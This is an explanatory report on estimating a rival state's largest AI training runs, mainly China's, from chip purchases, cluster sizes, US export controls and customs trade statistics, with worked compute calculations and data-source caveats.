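# Chip purchases and cluster building as evidence of a rival's largest AI training runs

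## What a concentrated training effort is and why chips are watched

In a concentrated training effort, a company or state assigns an unusually large share of its available AI chips to one training programme. Governments and researchers want early notice of such efforts in rival countries because growth in the computing power behind the largest models has driven much of the improvement in AI since 2010, and because they may otherwise learn of an effort only when the finished model is released. Outsiders can seldom observe a training run directly, but chips are easier to follow. A handful of firms make them, each one costs as much as a car, many cross a border before they reach their user, and since October 2022 the United States has required licences for sales of the most advanced ones to China. Most of the public evidence therefore concerns China.

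### The hardware of a training run

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built to do very many simple calculations at once, as AI models require. Nvidia's H100 and H200 are accelerators, as are Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend series. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research institute Epoch AI, the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million accelerators by late 2025, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all of the world's supply. Huawei is the main exception. It turned to a separate manufacturing chain after US controls restricted its access to TSMC.

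Advanced accelerators have high-bandwidth memory (HBM) next to the processor, stacked memory that supplies it with data very quickly. With slower memory, much of the chip's computing power would go unused, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. CSIS cites an industry analyst's estimate that HBM makes up roughly half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia accelerator. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of it. Finished accelerators come with HBM already inside, so a company that buys it separately is usually making its own accelerators. Those purchases help show how many chips will exist later, but they are weak evidence about any training run now in progress.

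Manufacturers mount accelerators in servers, commonly eight per server for the H200, so it matters whether a press report counts modules or chips. Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) gives the first H200 shipments Nvidia planned for China as 5,000 to 10,000 modules, or 40,000 to 80,000 chips.

A cluster is a group of servers joined by a network fast enough for all of them to work on one training run. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines an AI supercomputer as a system on one contiguous campus that can support training large models. In January 2019 the leading system with the most chips had 27,648 accelerators. By March 2025 xAI's Colossus had 200,000. Its hardware was worth about $7 billion and it needed about 300 megawatts of power.

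Clusters do two kinds of work, training and inference. Training creates or improves a model by running enormous amounts of data through it and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers. Inference runs the finished model for its users. Most accelerators can do either, which is much of why purchase figures are hard to interpret. Pilz and colleagues found that companies had expanded their computing power both to conduct larger training runs and to serve a fast-growing number of users, and a shipment of chips looks the same in both cases.

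A large training run needs many chips to finish in a useful time. Work that takes 100,000 accelerators three months would take 1,000 of them 25 years. Developers can also increase training compute by using faster chips or running them for longer. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites an Epoch AI analysis that attributes about 40% of the growth in training compute to more chips, about 33% to longer runs and about 27% to better chips.

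The chips also have to be connected. In a typical run, each accelerator processes part of the data or holds part of the model, and the accelerators must combine their results before the next step can begin. They repeat this exchange a huge number of times, so a slow network leaves expensive chips idle. Inference needs less from the network, since one server or a small group of servers can answer a user's request without exchanging data with the rest. A company can serve its customers well from 100,000 chips spread over fifty sites, but it would have difficulty training a single model on them. That difficulty may shrink, as Pilz and colleagues expect power shortages to push some companies towards training across several locations.

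### What counts as concentrated

Two companies can buy the same chips but arrange them very differently, and their import records may not show the difference. Suppose each owns chips with the combined computing speed of 100,000 Nvidia H100s, or 100,000 H100-equivalents. One company has put 80,000 H100-equivalents into a single cluster, while the other runs ten clusters of 10,000. The *concentration share* is the computing power of an actor's largest cluster divided by the computing power of all its chips, so it is 80% for the first company and 10% for the second.

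The concentration share describes what an actor is able to do. The operator of an 80,000-chip cluster may still divide it among dozens of jobs, with no concentrated training effort. "Unusually large" has no natural threshold, so an analyst has to compare the actor with its own earlier practice and with other developers. Absolute size also matters. A small laboratory that commits all of its 2,000 chips to one run is fully concentrated, but a big technology company could carry out a run many times larger with a tenth of its fleet.

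### Ordered, delivered, installed, assigned

News reports about chip purchases often run together four quantities that can lie hundreds of thousands of chips apart.

*Chips ordered* are requests or commitments. A buyer may cancel or ask for more than it expects to get, or a change in the law may block the order. When the US government told Nvidia in April 2025 that it needed a licence to export its H20 chip to China, the company took a $4.5 billion charge for excess H20 inventory and purchase obligations (Nvidia, 2025).

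*Chips delivered* have reached the buyer, but whether chips count as delivered can depend on which border is used. In late 2026, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to two people cited in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. US licensing rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so those chips had arrived for the purposes of US export controls, but mainland developers still could not use them.

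*Chips installed* are chips running in a data centre. Running them requires network switches, host processors, storage, cooling, power equipment and a building. Epoch AI leaves these out of its estimates of chip cost because they belong to the data centre. Electricity is the hardest requirement to secure quickly. A single accelerator draws around 1,000 watts at full load, and where the grid cannot supply enough power, the chips sit in warehouses.

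*Chips assigned to one run* are part of the installed total. The others serve users, run experiments, train smaller models or wait for repair. The operator knows the split from its scheduling records, but an outsider usually learns it only if the developer publishes it.

The losses at each step multiply. If a company orders 100,000 chips, receives 70,000, installs 50,000 of those and assigns 15,000 to its largest run, the reported order is more than six times the size of the run. These figures are invented, but the steps are ordinary. Purchases can also understate a run, because a developer can train on chips it never bought. Pilz and colleagues point out that many of the systems they list are available remotely, for instance through cloud services, so a cluster's location does not show who uses it.

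### Indicators, necessary conditions and diagnostic signs

In intelligence work, an indicator is an observable event or condition that analysts select in advance because its presence or absence should change their estimate of what a rival is doing. Fuel near the frontier is a *necessary condition* of an attack, but an army also burns fuel on exercises. Fresh blood supplies at field hospitals are much stronger evidence, because an army has much less reason to send them unless it expects casualties. They are a *diagnostic sign*, an observation that would be unlikely under the other explanations.

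A very large training run requires chips, but so does nearly everything else a technology company does with AI. Fast-rising chip purchases are therefore normal in the industry. Epoch AI reports that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, and that leaders at most major AI companies have publicly said they want more chips than they can get.

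Analysts measure the strength of an indicator by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the effort exists divided by its probability if the effort does not. Multiplying the odds before the observation by this ratio gives the odds after it. The table shows this calculation for two indicators, assuming the analyst starts with a 10% belief that a concentrated effort is under way. All the input probabilities are illustrative.

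| Observation | Probability if there is an effort | Probability if there is none | Likelihood ratio | Belief after seeing it | Belief after looking and not seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surge in chip purchases | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 12% | 4% |
| One site with power and fast networking for most of the buyer's chips | 50% | 5% | 10 | 53% | 6% |

On these numbers, finding a surge in purchases barely raises the analyst's belief in a concentrated effort, while finding a single large site raises it from one in ten to better than even. The last column shows that failing to find a surge cuts the belief by more than half, because such an effort almost always requires one. Purchase data can therefore do more to rule out an effort than to establish one.

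An actor that already owns enough chips can begin its largest run without buying more, so an absence of purchases doesn't rule one out. The absence is also evidence only to the extent that outsiders would have seen any purchases. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all the computing power in the country.

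### The controls behind the purchase data

Chinese companies time their chip purchases around government rules as well as their own needs. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control office, set the basic licence requirement in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). The original test for a restricted chip took account of interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which a chip exchanges data with others. A year later, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) dropped that test and added one based on performance density, to catch chips designed to fall just under the old limits. It also extended the licence requirement to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world, which brought purchases through foreign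 subsidiaries under the controls.

Chinese firms could still buy massive volumes of high-bandwidth memory, CSIS notes, until the bureau announced controls in *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024). The following spring, Washington also restricted the H20, a weaker accelerator that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Nellis and Freifeld reported for Reuters, in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, that the chip's fast connections had raised concerns about its use in supercomputers. Washington relented within months. Fortune (2025) reported that the first H20 licences were issued in July, though Nvidia booked no revenue from H20 sales to China in the quarter that ended that month.

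The more powerful H200 followed when the bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The rule itself, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at 50% of the volume shipped to customers in the United States. The rule covers only exports from the United States, after testing by an American laboratory, so lawfully shipped H200s should appear in US export figures even though TSMC makes them in Taiwan.

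| Date | Control | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022; chip rules in force 21 October | Licences for advanced chips and supercomputer items bound for China | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| 17 October 2023; chip rules in force 16 November | New performance tests; licences for Chinese-headquartered firms worldwide | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| 2 December 2024; compliance with some provisions from 31 December | Country-wide controls on advanced HBM | Bureau of Industry and Security |
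| 9 April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 | Nvidia |
| July 2025 | First H20 licences for approved Chinese buyers | Fortune |
| 8 December 2025 (announcement); rule in force 15 January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200 and similar chips | Bureau of Industry and Security; Bureau of Industry and Security |

The gaps of two to four weeks between announcement and effect in 2022, 2023 and 2024 gave buyers a reason to take delivery early, whatever they planned to use the chips for.

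Beijing also limits chip purchases. Fortune (2025) relayed accounts from Bloomberg and the Financial Times that Chinese officials were pressing companies in August 2025, particularly those with government ties, to stop buying Nvidia chips. By 2026 the government was deciding how many H200s could enter the country. These limits are less well documented than the American ones. The evidence is mainly press reports citing unnamed people, and the two Chinese agencies named in CNA's report did not answer requests for comment. The limits still affect import figures, since low imports may reflect Beijing's refusal to admit chips that companies badly want, and a sudden jump may mean only that officials have approved a backlog of orders.

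## Estimating a training run from a number of chips

The size of a training run in FLOP is the number of chips multiplied by the rated speed of each chip, the utilisation and the length of the run in seconds:

*training FLOP = chips × rated speed × utilisation × seconds*

A chip's rated speed is the maximum number of operations per second its manufacturer advertises. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the training run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or results from other chips.

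### A run on 100,000 H100s

Suppose a developer trains one model on 100,000 H100s for 90 days at 40% utilisation. An H100 is rated at about 989 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers, a common format for training.

1. On paper, 100,000 chips at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second provide 9.89 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second.
2. At 40% utilisation, they achieve 3.96 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second.
3. Ninety days are 7,776,000 seconds, so the run comes to about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a 3 followed by 26 zeros.

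Published figures for clusters usually give only the combined advertised speed of the chips. Pilz and colleagues, for example, put xAI's Colossus at 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second, the total for its 200,000 chips.

Utilisation is harder to find than rated speed. Epoch AI had utilisation estimates for only 22 of the models in one of its studies. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15% to 35% for the main training phase at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. They chose a lower range than usual because the H800, Nvidia's version of the H100 for China, exchanges data with other chips more slowly. At 15% utilisation, the estimate for the example run falls from 3 × 10²⁶ to 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

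Denain and Wu rearrange the formula to convert a run's FLOP into dollars. The example run takes 216 million chip-hours, which would cost between $320 million and $650 million at their assumed rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. MiniMax reported spending $141 million on research and development compute in the year to September 2025, so it could not have rented the chips for such a run at those prices.

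The example is close in scale to the largest runs with decent public estimates. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, based on the hardware, the training time and public statements by xAI and Elon Musk. It estimates 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4. The example cluster would need about 135 days to match Grok-3 and about six to match GPT-4.

No good public estimates of training compute exist for the closed models of 2026, because their developers do not publish the necessary details. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on closed frontier models are limited after early 2025. Researchers can try to infer a model's training compute from its benchmark scores, but when Epoch AI tried this on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the one for DeepSeek-v2 was 4.6 times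 too high. Epoch AI does not use the method for reasoning models, which do extra computation while they answer. An analyst who estimates a Chinese run from chips therefore has no reliable figure for a current American run to compare it with.

### From a national stock to one run

The example starts with chips that a developer has already assigned to one run. An analyst who starts with a country's whole stock has to estimate how many of those chips could reach the run:

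*chips on the run = stock × share delivered × share working × concentration share × share used for training*

The *share delivered* matters most when the count comes from orders. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* works mainly from suppliers' revenue and prices, and tries to count only chips that have reached customers and are ready to install. The share delivered is close to 100% for a count like this.

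The *share working* is lower because installation takes time. The cloud company CoreWeave disclosed a gap of about three months between receiving hardware and earning money from it, which it had cut to weeks by late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). A delay leaves a larger share of chips idle when the stock is growing faster. If the stock triples in a year, as the world's did in 2025, about a quarter of all chips will have arrived in the last three months. Epoch AI estimates that suppliers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which 16 million were running if installation took three months and 12 million if it took six. If a country's stock grew by only half each year, a three-month delay would leave about a tenth of its chips idle.

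Some installed chips also sit idle because there are too few customers or because they need repair. The fleet's operating rate accounts for these idle chips. It is separate from utilisation, since a cluster can run all its chips and still achieve only 30% of their rated speed.

A single developer can have a high *concentration share*. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana held roughly two-fifths of the computing power available to Anthropic at the end of 2025. A country's share should normally be lower than that of its most concentrated developer, because rival companies divide the country's computing power.

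Denain and Wu's main finding helps in estimating the *share used for training*, but it is easy to misapply. Final training runs, which produced the released models, took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. The figures for Z.ai and MiniMax, over roughly the following year, were 12.3% and 22.6%. Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. These are shares of a year's spending, not of the chips in use during a run. A run that occupied 40% of a company's chips for three months would account for 10% of its chip-time that year, so an analyst who multiplied the company's chips by 10% would underestimate the number of chips in the run by a factor of four. The share also has to describe the largest cluster rather than the whole country, because a cluster built for training probably does more training than the average one.

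Epoch AI has estimated part of this chain for Meta at the end of 2025, with a 90% range for each step. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents (1.9 to 2.8 million), and 74% of them were operating (62% to 91%). About 52% of the operating chips (33% to 81%) were available to its AI laboratory, and Meta used the rest to select advertisements and posts for its social networks. Including some rented capacity, the laboratory had about 1 million H100-equivalents (0.6 to 1.6 million).

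Although Meta is a listed company that discloses a good deal about its hardware, the result covers only the laboratory's total, not its largest run, which could be far smaller. The largest run Meta disclosed in 2025, for a model called Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000 H100s. Meta had a cluster of 100,000 at the time and had owned more than 700,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, so the run used less than 5% of its stock.

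The next table gives illustrative ranges for a stock of one million H100-equivalents, a round number rather than an estimate for any country.

| Factor | Low | High | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share delivered | 70% | 95% | 1.4 |
| Share working | 60% | 90% | 1.5 |
| Concentration share | 5% | 30% | 6 |
| Share of that cluster used for the training run | 30% | 90% | 3 |
| Utilisation | 15% | 40% | 2.7 |
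| Length of run | 60 days | 180 days | 3 |

The low values together give 6,300 chips and a run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while the high values give 231,000 chips and 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, nearly 300 times as much compute. All six inputs are unlikely to be at their extremes at once, so this range overstates the uncertainty. If each row is an independent 90% range, symmetric on a log scale, the central estimate is about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the 90% range runs from 2 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶, which is still a factor of 14. The bottom of that range is about the size of GPT-4's training run, and the top is about the size of the run in the 100,000-chip example.

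The concentration share contributes more to this uncertainty than any other input. Knowing it exactly could cut the uncertainty from a factor of 14 to about 7, while knowing the share delivered exactly would leave it above 13. On these assumptions, evidence about the largest cluster would improve the estimate far more than better purchase data.

### What H100-equivalents hide

A national stock contains many kinds of chip, so analysts need a common unit to add them up. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) describes the usual method, which divides a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's 1,979 trillion operations per second, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Amazon's Trainium2, at 1,299 trillion, counts as 0.66 of an H100, and Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3. For chips that can't use 8-bit numbers, Epoch AI uses the chip's 16-bit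 speed instead.

The method counts only a chip's rated arithmetic speed. Nvidia's H200 and H800 each count as one H100, although the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80 and the H800 has slower links between chips. A hundred thousand of any of the three would give the same total, but they would not train a large model equally fast. When a model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, the developer has to split it across several, and the run then depends more heavily on the links between them.

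Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its own memory, matters particularly for inference, because a model must reread its internal numbers for each piece of an answer it produces. Epoch AI has introduced a separate index for inference that accounts for memory and for communication between chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, global capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year on this index, while the world's 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold.

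The choice of number format also changes the ranking of chips. Epoch AI counts the Siyuan 590, from the Chinese designer Cambricon, as 0.26 of an H100, based on a reported 8-bit speed of 512 trillion operations per second. Using the reported 16-bit speed of 345 trillion would raise that to 0.35. Public specifications for the chip are scarce and inconsistent, so either figure could be wrong. The advantage of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips over the H100 generation is well documented, but it varies with the job. The think tank IFP says they are substantially more powerful for 4-bit work, for example, but a developer who trains in 16-bit gets no benefit from that.

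Software affects how much of the rated speed a developer can use. Engineers who have spent years tuning programs for Nvidia's chips must redo part of that work for Huawei's or Cambricon's, and until they finish, their programs use less of the rated speed. Failures also matter more as a cluster grows. If each chip broke down once every five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 would lose one about every 26 minutes. Because the chips work in step, a single breakdown can halt the whole run until the operator replaces the chip and reloads saved progress.

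The national total is also misleading because it combines different generations of chips. A stock of one million H100-equivalents might consist of old A100s, export versions of the H100, smuggled Blackwells and several kinds of domestic chip. In one cluster, the faster chips would often wait for the slower ones, and developers generally avoid such mixtures for a large run. Epoch AI also does not subtract retired chips, although it expects the effect to be small while the stock is growing fast.

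For conventional training, most of these omissions make a varied national stock look more useful than it is.

### What a chip count can rule out

A chip count can set an upper limit on the size of a training run. The analyst assumes that the actor has received, installed and connected every chip and uses them all to train one model, with good utilisation and a long run. With 10,000 H100s, 40% utilisation and nine months, the limit is 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is a fifth of the estimate for Grok-3, so the actor could not have matched that run even if it had stopped all its other work.

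The calculation can rule out a training run only if the chip count is an upper limit. An analyst should therefore use the high end of the stock estimate and include chips that the actor may have smuggled in, rented abroad or linked across several sites.

Having many chips does not prove that an actor plans a large run. Under the same assumptions, a million H100s could supply 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about twenty times the compute used to train Grok-3, but their owners may not plan a run of that size. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest site at the time could instead complete more than 20 runs of GPT-4's size in a month.

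A developer can acquire more chips and still use less compute to train its next model. Epoch AI believes GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, even though OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. OpenAI had found that additional compute brought better returns in the later stages of training, and it could not yet expand those stages to GPT-4.5's scale. An outsider who saw only the growth in OpenAI's computing budget would probably have predicted a larger run.

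### Where the ceiling gives way

The maximum compute that a given number of chips can supply grows in direct proportion to the length of the training run. According to Epoch AI, training times for frontier language models have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. Run length has an economic limit, because a developer who starts early commits to the chips and methods available then, while one who waits can use better ones.

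A simple model gives the best length for a run that must finish on a fixed date. With fixed technology, a run of *d* years does work proportional to *d*. But starting *d* years early means using older technology, which multiplies the work by e^(−*gd*), where *g* is the rate of progress. The product of *d* and e^(−*gd*) is greatest when *d* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve about 3-fold a year and that the computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.35-fold a year. Together these rates make *g* about 1.4, so the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

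A determined state could train for longer than that. If export controls have cut a country off from better chips, it also has less to gain by waiting. With no hardware progress at all, the same formula gives about 11 months, which would raise the ceiling by more than a quarter.

More efficient algorithms don't change the ceiling in FLOP, but they make it a weaker guide to the resulting model's performance. If algorithms improve 3-fold a year, a developer can reach the same performance two years later with a ninth of the computing power. The 100,000-chip run would then need only about 11,000 chips for the same 90 days. Epoch AI estimates that the rate is between 2-fold and 6-fold a year. It also observes that DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on at least some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute. Denain and Wu add that a company behind the frontier can skip some experiments by learning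 from the leaders, for example by training on the output of their models.

Reinforcement learning also complicates the estimate because it uses less of a chip's rated speed. In this stage of training, the model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring system rates them, and the developer adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, which accounts for the lower utilisation. Denain and Wu put utilisation for reinforcement learning at 5% to 20% in their main text but 1% to 10% in their appendix, which suggests that such figures are rough. At 10%, the 100,000 H100s would perform about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, a quarter of the total in the original example. Assuming 40% throughout would overstate the FLOP of a run that was largely reinforcement learning.

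The same feature weakens the link between a run and the largest cluster, because separate groups of servers can produce the attempts and send them to the cluster that updates the model. The chips producing attempts don't all need to be on one fast network. Chips with modest rated speed but plenty of memory can also do this work well, even though they count for little in H100-equivalents. For a model that depends heavily on reinforcement learning, an analyst should therefore base the ceiling on all the working chips the developer can access, including those that appear to be serving users.

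## National trade statistics

Analysts estimating a country's stock of chips often start with customs statistics, which nearly every country publishes monthly. These statistics cover goods from all suppliers, including companies that disclose nothing. But governments compile them to collect duties and measure the economy, and no standard category contains only AI chips.

### From a server to a published total

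Suppose a Taiwanese manufacturer sells 40 AI servers to a company in Malaysia. The manufacturer's customs broker files an export declaration with a product code, a value, a weight, usually a number of units, and the countries of origin and destination. The buyer's broker files a similar import declaration when the servers arrive. Each country's statistical office then adds up the declarations that share a product code, partner country and month. An outsider can download only the total, such as Taiwan's exports to Malaysia under code 8471.50 in March 2025, without the names of the buyers and sellers. The United States does much the same. According to AI Analytics' *CBP US Trade Statistics*, the customs service and the Census Bureau turn individual shipment records into monthly figures by product, country and port, going back to 1989.

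The product code comes from the Harmonized System (HS), a classification that the World Customs Organization maintains and almost all trading countries use. The first six digits of a code mean the same in every country that uses the system. For example, heading 8471 covers computers and their units, and 8471.50 covers the processing units among them. Countries may add more digits, and the United States uses ten in total.

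Import tables usually give the country where the goods originated, while export tables give the last destination known to the exporter. A server assembled in Malaysia and sold through a dealer in Hong Kong can therefore appear in China's records as an import from Malaysia and in Malaysia's records as an export to Hong Kong.

Trade figures come out quickly. The Department of Statistics Malaysia published its *Malaysia External Trade Statistics Bulletin December 2025* (2026) on 20 January, less than three weeks after the month ended. A data centre may take three months to put a new chip to work, so trade figures could in principle give some warning before a training run begins. But first figures can be revised. The department marked its December data as preliminary, and two analysts who download figures for the same month at different times may get different totals.

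### The codes that cover AI hardware

The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* measures AI-related trade by adding up trade under codes 8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30. Chips and memory shipped separately from servers and circuit boards fall under two other codes.

| HS code | Official scope | AI hardware it can include | Ordinary goods under the same code |
|---|---|---|---|
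| 8471.50 | Processing units | Complete AI servers | Office and web servers |
| 8471.80 | Other units of computers | Accelerator boards and modules | Graphics cards for games, adapter cards |
| 8473.30 | Computer parts and accessories | Accelerator boards and modules, server boards | Motherboards, memory modules, cases |
| 8542.31 | Processors and controllers | Accelerator chips before mounting | Phone processors, control chips for cars and appliances |
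| 8542.32 | Memory chips | HBM sold separately | Memory for phones, laptops and storage drives |

Accelerator boards appear in two rows because exporters and customs offices disagree about how to classify them. Nvidia puts its servers under code 8471.50 and its accelerators and graphics cards under 8473.30, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. Others, including the trade-data site OEC, use 8471.80 for servers.

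Ordinary goods make up a large part of these totals. World imports under the Federal Reserve's three codes were already $20 billion to $25 billion a month in 2022, before the AI hardware boom, and had reached about $50 billion by July 2025. If trade in ordinary equipment had stayed at its 2022 level, it would still have made up nearly half of the July 2025 total. The problem is worse for processors. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) uses code 8542.31 as a proxy for AI chips and reports $304 billion of world imports in 2023. Nvidia's total revenue in the financial year closest to 2023 was about $61 billion, so most of the $304 billion must have come from other kinds of processor.

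The same codes also miss chips that enter a country inside other products. AEI, an American think tank, reasons that the United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips, so its net imports should be around 15% of world production. American customs recorded only $40 billion of chip imports in 2023, about 3% of the world total. The rest arrive as components of phones, cars and computers, which have their own codes.

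HBM is the hardest item to find in trade statistics because it shares a six-digit code, 8542.32, with all other memory chips and often goes to countries that package or test chips for customers elsewhere. Topease's *Malaysia Trade Analysis 2026* (2026), a trade-services firm's blog post, reports that Malaysia's imports under this code rose 240% in the first half of 2026, to $19.49 billion. Malaysia has roughly 13% of the world's capacity for packaging and testing chips, and memory prices had climbed steeply, so the rise is very weak evidence about HBM.

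More detailed codes can narrow the categories. Waugh (2026), in *Trade in AI-Related Products*, used a language model to separate the ten-digit American codes for products used to build and run AI infrastructure from all other codes. The AI-related group made up 23% of US imports in 2025 and had grown by 73% since 2023, while other imports had grown by 3%. The method shows the size of the construction boom well but is less useful for counting accelerators, because the group includes many other things a data centre needs, and the last four digits of the American codes have no counterpart in Chinese or Malaysian records.

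### Unit values

An analyst can learn more by dividing the declared value by the number of units. Tom's Hardware's *China claims chip exports nearly doubled to $177 billion* reports that China exported 179.44 billion integrated circuits worth $177.28 billion in the first half of 2026. That comes to 99 cents each, so the vast majority were simple, cheap parts. By contrast, Malaysian customs valued the 30 AI servers in Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026) at about $12.2 million, or $407,000 each.

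Most totals lie somewhere in between because they mix cheap and expensive goods. Suppose a month's imports under 8471.50 consist of 40 AI servers at $400,000 and 4,000 ordinary servers at $5,000. The total is $36 million for 4,040 units, an average of about $8,900. AI servers account for 44% of the value but only 1% of the units. An analyst who knows both prices can recover the number of AI servers from the average:

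*share of AI servers = (average value − ordinary price) ÷ (AI server price − ordinary price)*

Here the share is 3,900 divided by 395,000, or about 1%, which recovers the 40 servers. The result is sensitive to the assumed prices. If the analyst assumed that ordinary servers cost $6,000, the same data would yield only 30 AI servers.

Weight offers a second check, particularly where exporters count units differently. One broker may declare a rack with 72 accelerators as a single unit, and another may declare each board separately. Value per kilogram doesn't depend on that choice. An eight-accelerator server weighs about 130 kilograms, so at $400,000 it is worth roughly $3,000 a kilogram. An ordinary server that weighs 20 kilograms and costs $5,000 is worth $250 a kilogram.

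Neither measure separates price from volume when prices change. The value of China's chip exports rose 96% in the first half of 2026, but much of the increase came from higher memory prices. A rise in average value can mean that a country has begun to import AI servers, or that it is paying more for the same kinds of servers as before.

### Hubs and conflicting records

UN trade data treat Hong Kong and mainland China separately, so a chip shipped from Taiwan to Shenzhen through Hong Kong counts as an import in both places. Adding the two totals counts the chip twice unless the compiler removes trade between them. Combined imports by China and Hong Kong under the Federal Reserve's three codes rose from $8.8 billion in February 2025 to $18.7 billion in March, then fell to $12.1 billion in April. A swing that large plainly reflects a real change in trade, but the number of accelerators involved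 depends on how much of the increase was ordinary equipment and how much was counted twice.

H200s bound for China also pass through an American testing laboratory, so an analyst who counted only imports would attribute them to the United States.

Two countries can also classify the same goods differently, even when both report honestly. The next table shows totals of the Federal Reserve's monthly figures for Taiwan's trade with the United States from January to July 2025.

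| HS code | Exports in Taiwan's records | Imports in US records |
|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | $19.1 billion | $27.6 billion |
| 8471.80 | $32.7 billion | $8.8 billion |
| 8473.30 | $9.6 billion | $23.0 billion |
| All three | $61.5 billion | $59.4 billion |

The totals agree to within about 3%, but Taiwan records nearly four times as much under 8471.80 as the United States does. Taiwanese exporters evidently use that code for many goods that American importers declare as parts or as processing units. The code exporters choose can also change from month to month. Taiwan's recorded exports to the United States under 8473.30 rose from $1.0 billion in June 2025 to $4.8 billion in July, while US imports under the same code fell from $3.3 billion to $3.0 billion. Taiwan's exports across all three codes grew by only 13%, so an analyst using Taiwan's figure for 8473.30 alone would have mistaken a change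 in coding for a surge in computer parts.

### Epoch AI's count of chip imports

In October 2026 Epoch AI published the AI Chip Imports explorer, a database that estimates where the world's AI chips have gone since 2022. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports the database's main result, that about 72% of AI computing power ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The estimate combines customs records from around the world with data on domestic production. Customs records alone can miss part of China's share because some chips, such as Huawei's, can go from a Chinese factory to a Chinese data centre without crossing a border.

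The database uses a manufacturing bottleneck to pick out AI chips from the broad HS codes. Nearly all advanced AI chips go through packaging in Taiwan, the step that joins the processor and its memory in one component (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). Their first international journey therefore usually starts there, so Taiwan's exports are a much narrower starting point than world trade in computers. Many accelerators then go to factories in countries such as Mexico, which mount them in servers and ship the servers on. Any estimate of where chips end up has to track these server shipments too, or it will count assembly countries as users.

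The American share has risen over time. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, gives Epoch AI's yearly figures as 60% to 63% for 2022 to 2024, about 72% for 2025 and 78% for the first half of 2026. The overall figure can reach 72% only if the first half of 2026 added at least about as much computing power as 2022 to 2024 combined. The cumulative shares therefore mostly reflect the 18 months to mid-2026.

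China received about 18% of the chips by number. If these held 10% of the computing power, the average chip sent to China had about half the computing power of the average chip sent elsewhere. An analyst using chip counts alone would then overestimate China's capacity by nearly a factor of two.

Methods that rely on customs records can miss smuggling, because a chip imported into Malaysia and then secretly sent to China is still counted as Malaysia's. The possible error is moderate on a world scale, since Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is about 3% of the 20 million sold worldwide by the end of 2025. If the database had counted all of them in other countries, correcting this would raise China's share from about 10% to about 13%.

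"Ended up in" refers to the chips' physical location. A separate database, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, lists which companies own chips, but not which companies use them. Chips in an American cloud company's data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia, would count as Malaysian by location and American by owner.

### The gap between Malaysian and Chinese records

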